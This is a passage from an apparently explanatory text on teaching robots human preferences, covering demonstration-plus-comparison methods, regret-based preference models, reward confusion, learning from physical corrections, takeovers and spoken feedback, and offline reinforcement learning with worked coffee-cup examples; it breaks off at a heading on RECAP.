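Even with well-chosen questions, learning is slow if the robot starts with no information about what the person wants. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, which asks for a demonstration first. The robot applies Bayesian IRL to the demonstration, then uses comparisons to narrow down the weights. One demonstration of the detour would make a high w_l more likely, and the robot could then ask how many seconds of delay the owner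 would accept.

In tests with simulated people, one demonstration and 10 comparisons produced a reward as accurate as about 30 comparisons alone did in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in a task where an arm reached for a target. More demonstrations didn't always help. In the arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, starting with three demonstrations worked worse than starting with one, but better than starting with none. Poor demonstrations can lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights, and it then needs more comparisons to correct this.

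The later DemPref paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proves that collecting demonstrations before asking comparison questions yields at least as much information as any other order, if people follow the noisy choice model and the robot picks questions by information gain. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can use it to design better questions only if it comes first.

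Palan and colleagues also tried including the demonstration in the comparisons. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and whichever they rank highest goes into the next question. This guarantees at least one sensible option each time, and it helped most when the original demonstration was poor.

In the 15-person study described earlier, a robot that had learned from demonstrations alone often gave so much weight to avoiding an obstacle that it didn't try to reach its target when a test scene placed the obstacle closer. People preferred the robot trained with DemPref, but they didn't find the method significantly easier to use. Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for the robot to generate each question, and one couldn't tell what the questions were meant to find out.

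### When the robot has only camera images

All these methods assume that a designer has listed the features that might matter, so the robot only has to learn a few weights. A policy that works from camera images has no such list. Its reward model has to learn from the comparisons that the laptop matters and the colour of the desk doesn't, which takes far more answers. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

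Their method, RAPL (representation-aligned preference-based learning), spends people's answers on learning what to look at. It starts with a pretrained *vision encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers:

1. A person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst.
2. Training adjusts the encoder so that the best video ends up closer to the middle one than to the worst. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with distances between videos in place of rewards.
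3. To measure the distance between two videos, the method pairs up their frames in the way that gives the smallest total mismatch, a calculation known as *optimal transport*.
4. The robot's reward at each moment is higher the more closely its camera image matches the corresponding part of a video that the person liked.

Tian and colleagues tested this on a real arm that had to pick up a cup by its handle, move a fork without touching the tines, and lift a bag of crisps by its edge. For each task, a person ranked 20 sets of videos. The researchers used the resulting reward to generate 200 artificial rankings, then trained the policy on them with DPO. The table shows how often the arm behaved as the person wanted in 15 layouts. "Ordinary" means a reward model that maps images directly to a score and also supplies artificial rankings.

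| Task | Before training | Ordinary, 20 rankings | Ordinary, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 human rankings, no reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 20% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Fork | 20% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Crisps | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 60% |

RAPL did about as well as the method that used 100 human rankings, with a fifth of the human work, although it did worse on the fork task. With 15 layouts, a gap of ten percentage points is only one or two attempts. On the crisps task, a reward built on an encoder trained on task videos, with no human rankings, reached 60%, so the rankings may have added little there.

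In simulation, a program supplied the preferences, so the researchers could vary the number of rankings. With RAPL, a simulated arm pushed objects together in about 70% of attempts after 150 rankings, 65% after 100, 58% after 50 and 45% after 25. The ordinary reward model reached only about 10% with 150. RAPL had an advantage because its reward also used ten expert demonstrations as examples to match. But other encoders given the same demonstrations did about as badly as the ordinary reward model, which suggests that the tuned encoder accounted for most of the improvement.

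### What a choice means

Everything so far assumes that a person compares the total reward collected during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider the situations in which a clip starts and ends. They propose that people compare *regret*, or how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best that was possible. When actions have predictable results,

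regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward obtainable from a state onwards.

They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe, then speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a crash looks likely from the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose the car loses 100 points for a crash and 1 for a scrape.

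- Heading for the wall: the reward during the clip is 0. The best possible total was 0 at the start and is −100 at the end, so the regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100.
- Scraping past: the reward during the clip is −1. The best possible total was −1 at the start and is 0 at the end, so the regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

Someone who compared total reward would tend to pick the car that is about to crash, while someone who compared regret would pick the car that escaped, as most people surely would.

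The same problem affects short clips of the coffee task. Two clips that each show the first two seconds of a route, before the cup reaches the laptop, have equal total rewards. But an owner who minds the cup crossing the laptop can see where the arm is heading and will object.

Equal-length clips cause another problem for total reward. Suppose the true reward is −1 per second, but a reward model learns +1. Every two-second clip gains 4 points, so the differences between clips stay the same and the learned reward fits the comparisons just as well. But a policy trained on this reward would carry the cup around forever to collect points. Knox and colleagues prove that regret doesn't have this ambiguity. With unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model, a robot can recover a reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one.

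An experiment tested whether total reward or regret better describes people's choices. Fifty people learned the rules of a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid, then made 1,812 comparisons of short clips. On held-out choices, the average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made. Regret is better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Regret led to near-optimal policies more often than total reward when there were few comparisons, but both models led to them when there were many.

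Unlike laptop owners, these players had learned the reward rules in advance, in dollars. Regret is also harder to compute, because V depends on the best possible behaviour under a reward that is still changing. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that total reward remains appealing because it is simpler and has more research behind it. The paper also studies the opposite approach of influencing people to answer as the model assumes.

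If a developer assumes people compare behaviours by total reward when they judge by regret, the network learns each action's advantage, meaning how much worse it is than the best action available, and the developer mistakes this for a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error.

A developer can avoid much of this by showing whole attempts from the same starting position. If both attempts run to the end and actions have predictable results, the two models make the same predictions. They still differ when luck affects the outcome. If the arm tilts the cup over the keyboard and nothing happens to spill, the outcome is fine despite a bad decision. The developer should then tell people whether to judge the outcome or the decision.

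### Rewards that fit for the wrong reason

A reward model that predicts people's choices almost perfectly can still train a bad policy. Tien, He and colleagues showed this with three simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward, trained a network on them, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

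For an arm reaching for a target, the learned reward correctly predicted 97% of held-out comparisons, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. For a robot feeding a person with a spoon, prediction accuracy was 98%, and the success rate was 60% with the learned reward and 99% with the true reward. For a robot scratching an itch, prediction accuracy was 93%, and the success rate was 1% with the learned reward and 97% with the true reward. In each task, the learned reward rated the policy trained on it above the more successful policy trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the learned reward rather than the policy training.

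For example, nearly all the feeding robot's recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. In those clips, moving closer to the mouth was almost the same as moving towards the back of the head, and the network learned to reward something like the latter. The policy then moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and even behind it, because this scored higher than feeding them.

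A coffee robot could make the same mistake. If the laptop is on the left in every clip, "keep away from the laptop" and "keep right" predict the same choices. A policy trained on "keep right" would push the cup towards the right-hand edge of the desk and might push it off.

This is the same causal confusion that affects cloned policies, but it occurs in the learned reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it *reward confusion*. It can do more damage in a reward than in a cloned policy, because training searches for behaviour with a high score and so tends to leave the situations in which the score was accurate.

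Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. When they removed joint angles and speeds from the reaching arm's reward model, the policy improved drastically. Across their experiments, accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted how well the policy would do. The sensible check is to train a policy, watch what it does and have people compare its attempts with good ones. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the endless volleys in Pong this way. In the feeding task, one comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would expose the mistake. The developer can also vary the scenes beforehand, for instance by moving the laptop to the right in half the clips.

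### Comparing one quality at a time

An overall choice can also hide why people disagree. Suppose ten annotators compare the direct route with the detour, and they split 5 to 5 because half mostly weigh speed and half mostly weigh care. The difference in reward that best fits this vote is ln(5/5) = 0, the same as the robot would learn from two identical clips. Adding a thousand annotators with the same mix of views wouldn't change this estimate.

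Suppose we then ask the same ten people which route is faster and which is more careful. If one person makes a mistake on each question, they pick the direct route 9 to 1 for speed and the detour 9 to 1 for care. The learned difference is ln 9 = 2.20 in favour of the direct route on speed, and the same amount in favour of the detour on care. The robot keeps both facts and can use them for an owner in a hurry or one who is worried about the keyboard.

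Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) put this idea into practice in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They show annotators two complete attempts side by side. The annotators name the qualities that matter to them, such as "speed" or "hygiene", and say which attempt is better on each. These qualities are called *axes*.

A single reward model handles all the axes. It receives the images so far and the name of an axis, and because it builds on a pretrained vision-language model, it can relate words such as "fast" and "speed". For each pair, training minimizes

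loss = sum over axes of log(1 + exp(r(rejected | axis) − r(chosen | axis)))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to each axis separately. The chosen attempt can differ between axes. In the coffee example, training raises the direct route's score for speed and lowers its score for care.

The reward model scores every stored attempt on a fixed list of axes, and the researchers rescale the scores so that 0 is average for the dataset. They then train a VLA, π0.5, to copy all the attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written separately into its instruction rather than added together. This makes it a *reward-conditioned policy*. It might learn from a direct route labelled "speed 1.2, care −0.9" and a detour labelled "speed −0.8, care 1.1". A user who later wants careful behaviour writes a high care score into the instruction. The researchers can then run the new policy, collect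 comparisons of its attempts and train again.

They tested this on a real arm, giving each method 20 attempts at each of four tasks. The arm had to set a table, move toast to a plate, fold a pair of shorts, and put a cube into whichever of three bowls the user wanted. The results table compares their method with cloning that adds the robot's own successful attempts to the demonstrations, and with a version of their method that used overall comparisons.

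| Task | Cloning with successful attempts | Overall comparisons | Freeform Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate the toast | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold the shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube in the chosen bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The average gain over the next best method is 38 percentage points. A shortage of labels doesn't explain the poor results for overall comparisons. The researchers collected about as many labels for that version, except on the shorts task, where they still spent more annotation time on it. Overall choices were hard because each attempt could go wrong in a different way. In the toast task, for example, one attempt might pick up the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and another might use the spatula but drop it.

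The bowl task inflates the average somewhat, because it tests whether a user can steer the policy, and the other methods don't allow steering. Without that task, the gain is 33 points. The shorts result is also uncertain, since the difference between 11 and 6 successes in 20 attempts could be due to chance.

The two simulated tasks help separate the benefit of the axes from that of the reward-conditioned policy. In one, a robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order without dropping them. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded in 84% of attempts. A version that used overall comparisons and the same kind of policy succeeded in 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. When the researchers kept the separate axes but averaged the scores and used them to weight the training data, success fell to 18%. In this task, how the policy used the scores mattered far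 more than the number of axes.

The other simulated task gives better evidence for separate axes. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but its data contained fast attempts only for the left-hand peg. The researchers requested high scores on both speed and the right-hand peg, and the robot produced that combination, which no demonstration contained. It took about a third less time than a robot trained on overall comparisons. The same policy could also put the nut on the left-hand peg when the researchers changed the requested scores.

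Separate axes also made labelling more efficient. For the toast, annotators compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 judgements under 41 labels, many of them near-synonyms. Each judgement took about half as long as an overall choice, because annotators made several judgements for each pair of videos they watched. A pair still takes longer in total, since at the reported speed-up of 1.85 times per judgement, five judgements take about 2.7 times as long as one overall choice.

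The researchers fixed the axes in advance for the table, shorts and cube tasks, so most of the evidence that people can name useful axes themselves comes from the toast task. A fixed list can leave out something an owner cares about, and annotators who name their own axes will include it only if they notice it.

Torne and colleagues acknowledge that human comparisons remain expensive and that each trained policy is tied to a fixed set of axes. Adding a new axis, such as noise, would require retraining the policy. Somebody also has to choose the scores to request. The ten annotators' votes show that the detour is slower and more careful, but the owner still has to decide how much speed to give up for care.

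## Learning from corrections and spoken feedback

People can only compare two clips when the robot asks them to, but an owner who sees the arm heading for the laptop can immediately push it aside, take over the controls or tell it to go around. These responses come just when the robot is doing something wrong, but they are harder to interpret than a choice between two clips. A push changes several things about the route at once, and a shout of "careful!" doesn't identify which of them matters.

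### How a push changes the reward

Many robots give way when someone pushes them, then return to their planned path. The owner would have to hold the cup away from the laptop for the whole trip, and again on the next one. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treat a push as evidence that the robot's reward is wrong. When the robot feels a push, it does the following:

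1. It spreads the push smoothly along the planned path, so that a shove at one point bends the whole path. The bent path is its guess at what the person wanted.
2. It adds up the features of both paths, such as seconds and crossings.
3. It changes the weights on those features.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and continues the trip.

The rule for step 3 is

new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

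where α sets the size of the step. The rule follows from the noisy choice model, with an added penalty for the effort of pushing. Near the planned path, the log probability of a correction is roughly the difference in reward between the two paths, minus an effort term that doesn't depend on the weights. The rule maximizes this probability while keeping the weights close to their starting values.

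In the cup example, seconds and crossings both lower the reward, so each weight moves by α × (planned − corrected). Suppose the robot starts with w_t = w_l = 1 and plans the direct route, which scores −5 against −6 for the detour. The owner pushes the arm onto the detour. With α = 0.25,

w_t = 1 + 0.25 × (4 − 6) = 0.5

w_l = 1 + 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 1.25

The detour now scores −3 and the direct route −3.25, so after one push the robot goes around by itself.

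The push also halved w_t, although the owner wasn't trying to correct the robot's speed. If the reward had other terms, such as keeping the cup level, the robot would now spend more time on those too. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reduces this unintended learning by letting each push change only the weight that the person most likely meant to correct. With the same α, the owner would then have to push five times before w_l passed the tipping point of 2.

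The robot also has to pick the right weight to change. If it picks the weight for the feature that changed most, its choice depends on the units. The detour adds two seconds and removes only one crossing, so the robot would conclude that the push was about time. Losey and colleagues scale every feature between 0 and 1. If the designer measures time as a share of a 20-second limit, the change in time shrinks to 0.1 and the robot picks the crossing.

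Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people push a physical robot arm to correct it when it tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. People pushed less hard and for less time when the arm learned from their pushes than when it returned to its original plan. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it didn't, but they found it no more predictable. The researchers had chosen the goals and given the robot the relevant features, so the study shows that people can teach a known preference this way, but not that a robot can discover an unknown one.

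If the owner pushes the cup away from a paper notebook and the reward has no term for notebooks, the robot will adjust the weight of some other term. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot only compares its explanations with each other and doesn't check whether all of them are wrong.

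### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even with the right features, a push can be ambiguous. If a second cup stands beside the laptop, pushing the arm away from one also pushes it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose replaying the robot's motion unchanged while the person moves objects in a virtual copy of the scene, until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves the laptop away and leaves the second cup in place, the correction can only be about the laptop.

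Each edit gives a series of scenes that runs from bad to acceptable. A network learns a penalty that falls along the series, using a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model. Ngui and colleagues tried several networks. The *relational* one receives a description of each object and its position relative to the gripper, so moving the laptop left changes its input in the same way as moving the arm right. Two others represent the scene as a graph and learn how its objects relate.

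Every network learned the penalty from corrections to the robot's path when there was only a laptop to avoid. When a harmless cup stood next to the laptop, they all wrongly penalized the area around both objects. With scene edits, the relational network learned a penalty close to the true one, while the graph networks penalized too wide an area.

A third test used path corrections to teach the robot to avoid the laptop only when its arm carried an open cup. The graph networks did better here, with almost no error for the closed cup. The researchers made all the corrections and edits themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would edit scenes this cleanly. For example, a user might also move the second cup to tidy up.

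### What a takeover reveals

A person may need to do more than nudge a robot that is about to fail. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adapted DAgger so that a person watches the policy drive a car, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, steers back to safety and then returns control. The method adds only the person's actions during takeovers to the training data. Under plain DAgger, the car doesn't reliably respond to the expert's steering, which can make the expert steer worse.

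Policies trained with HG-DAgger, DAgger or behavioural cloning had to weave between parked cars. All of them started from the same 10,000 demonstrated actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the HG-DAgger policies left the road and hit cars less often than the others.

The timing of a takeover is informative too. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks together and recorded how much the networks' outputs differed whenever the driver took over. They used the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold for identifying situations in which the policy was likely to do badly.

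HG-DAgger learns nothing from the periods when the person leaves the robot alone. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use those periods as well, by modelling when people take over:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of own action − value expected from the robot − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. The second value depends on what the person thinks the robot will do, because they have to decide whether to take over before they see what it does.

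Suppose the laptop owner expects the arm to take the direct route, and the robot considers w_l = 3 and w_l = 1 equally likely, with w_t = 1. If w_l = 3, the owner gains 1 point by taking over. If w_l = 1, the owner gains nothing by taking over, because they would also choose the direct route. The table shows the probability the robot should then assign to w_l = 3.

| Effort c | After a takeover | After no takeover |
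|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

The harder it is for a person to take over from a robot, the stronger the evidence a takeover gives about their preferences, and the less the robot can infer when they don't take over. A robot that ignored effort would therefore infer too much from the inaction of someone who can't easily reach the controls.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their method on an arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, a task its initial policy couldn't do. After four rounds of three attempts each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while other methods that learn from takeovers improved little. In a separate study with ten people, their model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network.

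The model assumes that people know what to expect from the robot and react accordingly. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into holes. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the others. People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot and to give the better one corrections it didn't need. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes.

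Some participants may have given up on the worse robot because it never improved, even though the researchers had said it was learning. Whatever the reason, a robot that treats inaction as approval could be wrong most often early in training, when it makes the most mistakes.

A person's actions during a takeover aren't necessarily ideal either. If the cup is already above the keyboard, the owner may pull it back the way it came. That is a sensible rescue, but a policy that copied it as a demonstration could learn to move over the laptop and back out again. This is a concern for any method that trains on takeovers, including RECAP.

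### Before and after a correction

A more cautious reading is that the correction was better than what the robot was about to do. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses this reading to turn corrections into comparisons between the two. Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections that 120 people made while a robot arm picked up and placed objects to train networks that score the robot's behaviour from moment to moment.

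The comparisons from after the takeover set the corrected path against the planned one, either as a whole or at 30 matching points. Those from before the takeover rely on a guess about why people step in. One version assumes that the robot's behaviour looks worse and worse until the person acts, and another assumes that it first improves and then gets worse.

Wang and Fitzgerald tested the scores by using them to infer where the person wanted the object to go and to predict how many seconds remained before the takeover. For the first test, they measured the mismatch between the inferred and true goals, where 0 is perfect. The table shows average results from the stage at which they chose between versions of the method.

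| Comparisons used | Mismatch with true goal | Error in predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned paths as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected and planned paths at matching points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the takeover | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Rise, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The correction itself was most useful for inferring the goal, while the moments before it were most useful for predicting the takeover. Combining the matching-point comparisons with the steady decline worked about as well on each task as the better of the two alone. This was also true for people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

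Training also used the true goals, so the low mismatch doesn't show that corrections alone reveal what people want. Because every recording ended in a correction, the method predicted when a correction would come but not whether one would. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the scores to control a robot.

### Comments such as "move faster"

A comment can name the problem directly. "Stay further from the laptop" points to one feature, whereas choosing the detour over the direct route leaves the robot to work out why. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, trained a network on pairs of trajectories with sentences describing how they differed. It learned to place each trajectory at a point in an abstract space and to turn each sentence into a direction:

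improved trajectory = shown trajectory + direction of the comment

If a person watches a trajectory and says "move faster", the robot infers that they would prefer a faster trajectory and that this change matters more to them than the other changes they could have asked for. Both inferences are used to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Ten people used this method and ordinary comparisons to teach a robot arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. On average, they scored the language method 23.9% higher in a survey about the robot's learning and their experience with it. Each answer also took 11.3% less time, including typing. Nine people considered the language method time-efficient, while one said the same of comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, and six found the language method convenient.

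The robot chose its trajectories at random in both cases, so choosing more informative comparisons might have narrowed the gap. The method also needs training data that covers the objects people talk about, and the word "faster" alone leaves the amount unclear.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, introduces a method called FLEX that divides the work. Language tells the robot which features matter, and demonstrations tell it how much. When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model edits the robot's list of features in three steps:

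1. *Add* a missing feature, here the distance to the laptop, and write the code that computes it.
2. *Generalize* it to similar objects, such as other electronics.
3. *Mask* features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a bowl.

The robot then uses maximum entropy IRL to infer the weights from demonstrations. In simulated navigation tasks, with rewards scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible), an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the task required nothing more, but 0.59 when the robot needed to generalize an existing feature. FLEX achieved consistently higher rewards than the alternatives across the experiments, which included real people's comments and demonstrations on a real robot.

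When a robot generalizes, it guesses what else a person cares about. Someone who doesn't want it to carry coffee over a laptop may not mind it carrying coffee over a cheap calculator, so the robot should check before it takes long detours around every electronic device.

### Feedback from people with paralysis

People who find it impractical to push a robot's arm or answer dozens of questions can also teach the robot by speaking. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a robot helping in a kitchen, and each used three methods to give preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it announced its actions.

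| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All questions |
| Comparisons | 30 min (time limit) | About 41 of 153 |
| Free comments | 6 min 16 s | All task phases |

Comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. A language model related them to each person's physical and psychological needs, then wrote rules such as moving slowly when approaching the user. A different model checked that the rules were complete and unambiguous. Occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what participants had said.

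People found commenting less demanding than comparing on every measure of workload. But this comparison method went through every possible pair. A robot that chose which pairs to ask about would need fewer comparisons, though perhaps still too many for someone who tires easily. The questionnaire was the fastest method. Participants found it somewhat more mentally and physically demanding than commenting, but it is a reasonable option for three settings with a few levels each.

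### One model for every kind of feedback

Jeon and colleagues also treat pushes and comments as choices from a set of options, an approach they call *reward-rational choice*. A push or a comment isn't a trajectory, so the designer needs a *grounding*, which translates each option into robot behaviour.

| Feedback | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The chosen trajectory |
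| Push | All the pushes the person could have made | The planned path, bent by that push |
| Stop button | Press it or do nothing | Freezing on the spot, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any trajectory that fits the words |
| Praise or criticism | Praise or criticize | The robot's trajectory, or the one the person expected |

A robot shouldn't take instructions too literally, because a person chooses an instruction over other things they could have said. Standing still satisfies "don't go over the laptop", but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so.

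If each response depends only on the reward, the robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. For example, an owner who hits the stop button when they could have nudged the arm probably thought that no nudge would be enough.

### When the robot assumes the wrong options

A robot that is wrong about a person's options can draw seriously mistaken conclusions about their preferences. Suppose an owner with w_t = 1 and w_l = 3 demonstrates the direct route three times because a lamp blocks the detour, but the robot doesn't know about the lamp. If the robot initially considered w_l = 3 and w_l = 1 equally likely, it would lower its belief in w_l = 3 from 0.5 to 0.05. It should have stayed at 0.5, because the owner had only one available route and the demonstrations therefore gave no evidence about w_l.

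Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. They used small simulated worlds where the person wants short routes that avoid lava. In one case, the person could demonstrate only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumed a set of options in which this route was the longest and had the most lava, so it concluded that the person liked both lava and long trips.

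Most of the mistakes Freedman and colleagues simulated didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter, but a few caused large losses. The worst arose when the robot wrongly assumed the person could have chosen the best option, and also overlooked some of the options they really had. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's set included all the real options as well as the imaginary ones, compared with 2.06 when some real options were missing. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large set of options and checking with the person when a choice looks strange.

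Yang and colleagues' method could make a similar mistake. It assumes that a person who says "move faster" considered the other possible comments and found them less useful, but the person may not know that the robot understands "keep the cup level". Showing people what they can say would make that assumption more accurate.

### Which kind of feedback to ask for

Jeon and colleagues' framework also lets a robot choose which kind of feedback to ask for by weighing how much it expects to learn from each against the effort involved. In their simulations, the robot asked for demonstrations first and comparisons later, the same order as in DemPref. However, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* notes that approaches like this one need prior information about the tasks people have in mind.

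The studies above suggest the following choices.

| Situation | Feedback to ask for | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows little and the person can operate it well | A demonstration | The person may have had few options |
| The robot knows which features matter but not how to weigh them | Comparisons | Many questions tire people |
| The path is wrong and the person can safely reach the arm | A push | It may change unrelated weights |
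| Several objects could explain a push | A scene edit | No user study yet |
| The policy usually works but sometimes fails | Takeovers | Inaction isn't always approval |
| The robot has overlooked something | A comment | It doesn't say how much the thing matters |
| The person has limited movement or tires easily | A short questionnaire or free comments | Someone should check the resulting rules |

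In the cup example, the owner could first say "keep away from my laptop", which gives the robot the feature it needs. The robot could then learn the weights from a demonstration and a few comparisons.

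## Improving a policy from logged data

Once a robot has weights for seconds and crossings, it can score any route, but it still has to learn movements that score well. Learning them by practice would spill a lot of coffee and might damage a laptop. *Offline reinforcement learning* instead improves a policy from logged data, without new trials during training. Robots already produce such logs as they work, and people can add demonstrations and takeovers to them.

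### Why copying isn't enough

Suppose a log contains 100 trips across the desk: 40 by the detour, 40 over the laptop and 20 that ended in a spill. A cloned policy would reproduce this mixture and spill on about one trip in five. The developer could clone only the best trips, but that would discard most of the data, including any perfect grasps at the start of trips that ended in a spill.

Filtering whole trips also can't combine the good parts of different trips. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) used a simulated maze in which every logged trip ran between random points. Offline reinforcement learning joined pieces of these trips into continuous counter-clockwise laps, although the log contained no complete lap.

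To join pieces, the robot has to estimate how good each one is. The *value* V(s) is the total reward that a policy collects on average from state s onwards. (In the regret formula, V assumed the best possible behaviour. Here it describes what a particular policy does.) Q(s, a) is the total if the policy first takes action a. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average:

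advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For the laptop owner with weights 1 and 3, the detour scores −6 and the direct route −7. If the policy takes each route half the time, V at the start is −6.5. The detour then has an advantage of +0.5 and the direct route −0.5.

### Why untried actions look too good

A common way to learn Q is to build each estimate from the next one:

Q(s, a) ← reward + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the new policy would take there, and γ is the discount factor. This rule passes information between trajectories that go through similar states, which lets the robot join pieces of them. But if the log doesn't contain a′, the network's value for it is a guess.

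Suppose the best recorded move is worth −8, and the network estimates its value accurately. Ten unrecorded moves are each worth −10, but the network's estimates for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of these ten estimates is on average about −6.9, which is 3.1 too high. A policy that chooses the move with the highest estimate will therefore usually choose an unrecorded move that is worse than the best recorded one.

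In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would try the overestimated move, get a poor result and lower its estimate. Offline, it can't try the move, so the error remains and the update rule spreads it to earlier states. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALOE* that the problem is worse in physical manipulation, where safety concerns limit exploration and the data cover few alternatives.

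### Staying close to the log

One remedy is *pessimism*, or lowering the value of actions that the log covers poorly. Some methods subtract a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the log. A penalty of 4 for an action recorded once falls to 0.4 for one recorded 100 times. Yang and colleagues train several value networks and use the lowest estimate. Such networks tend to give similar estimates where data are plentiful and different ones elsewhere, so taking the lowest mostly reduces the value of unfamiliar actions. When their robot sorted objects it hadn't seen before, using the lowest estimate worked better than using the average.

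*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains how IQL learns V only from recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. If errors on the better side count nine times as much as errors on the worse side, V in the cup example rises from −6.5 to 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−7) = −6.1, close to the value of the best recorded route.

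The robot also needs a way to turn values into a policy. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) clones the log but gives each action a weight:

weight = exp(advantage / temperature)

At a temperature of 1, the detour gets a weight of 1.65 and the direct route 0.61, so the new policy takes the detour 73% of the time instead of 50%. At a temperature of 0.2, it takes the detour 99% of the time. This formula is the exact solution when the goal is to maximize the policy's average advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the log. An action that never appears in the log gets no weight, even if the network gives it a high score.

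The drawback is that AWR makes little use of poor data. At a temperature of 0.2, a direct trip counts only 1/148 as much as a detour, so the robot learns almost nothing from half the log.

*Advantage conditioning* uses all of it. The developer labels each action good or bad, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and trains the policy to copy every action given its label. At run time, the robot always receives the label "good". By Bayes' rule, it then chooses actions with probability

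P(action | good) = P(action) × P(good | action) / P(good)

In theory, keeping only the actions whose advantage is above a threshold can't make the policy worse, because the advantages in any state average zero under the old policy and removing the lowest ones can only raise that average. This guarantee holds only if the estimated advantages are right and the network learns the labelled behaviour accurately. Torne and colleagues used a similar idea to train policies with separate scores for speed and care.

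### RECAP, step by step

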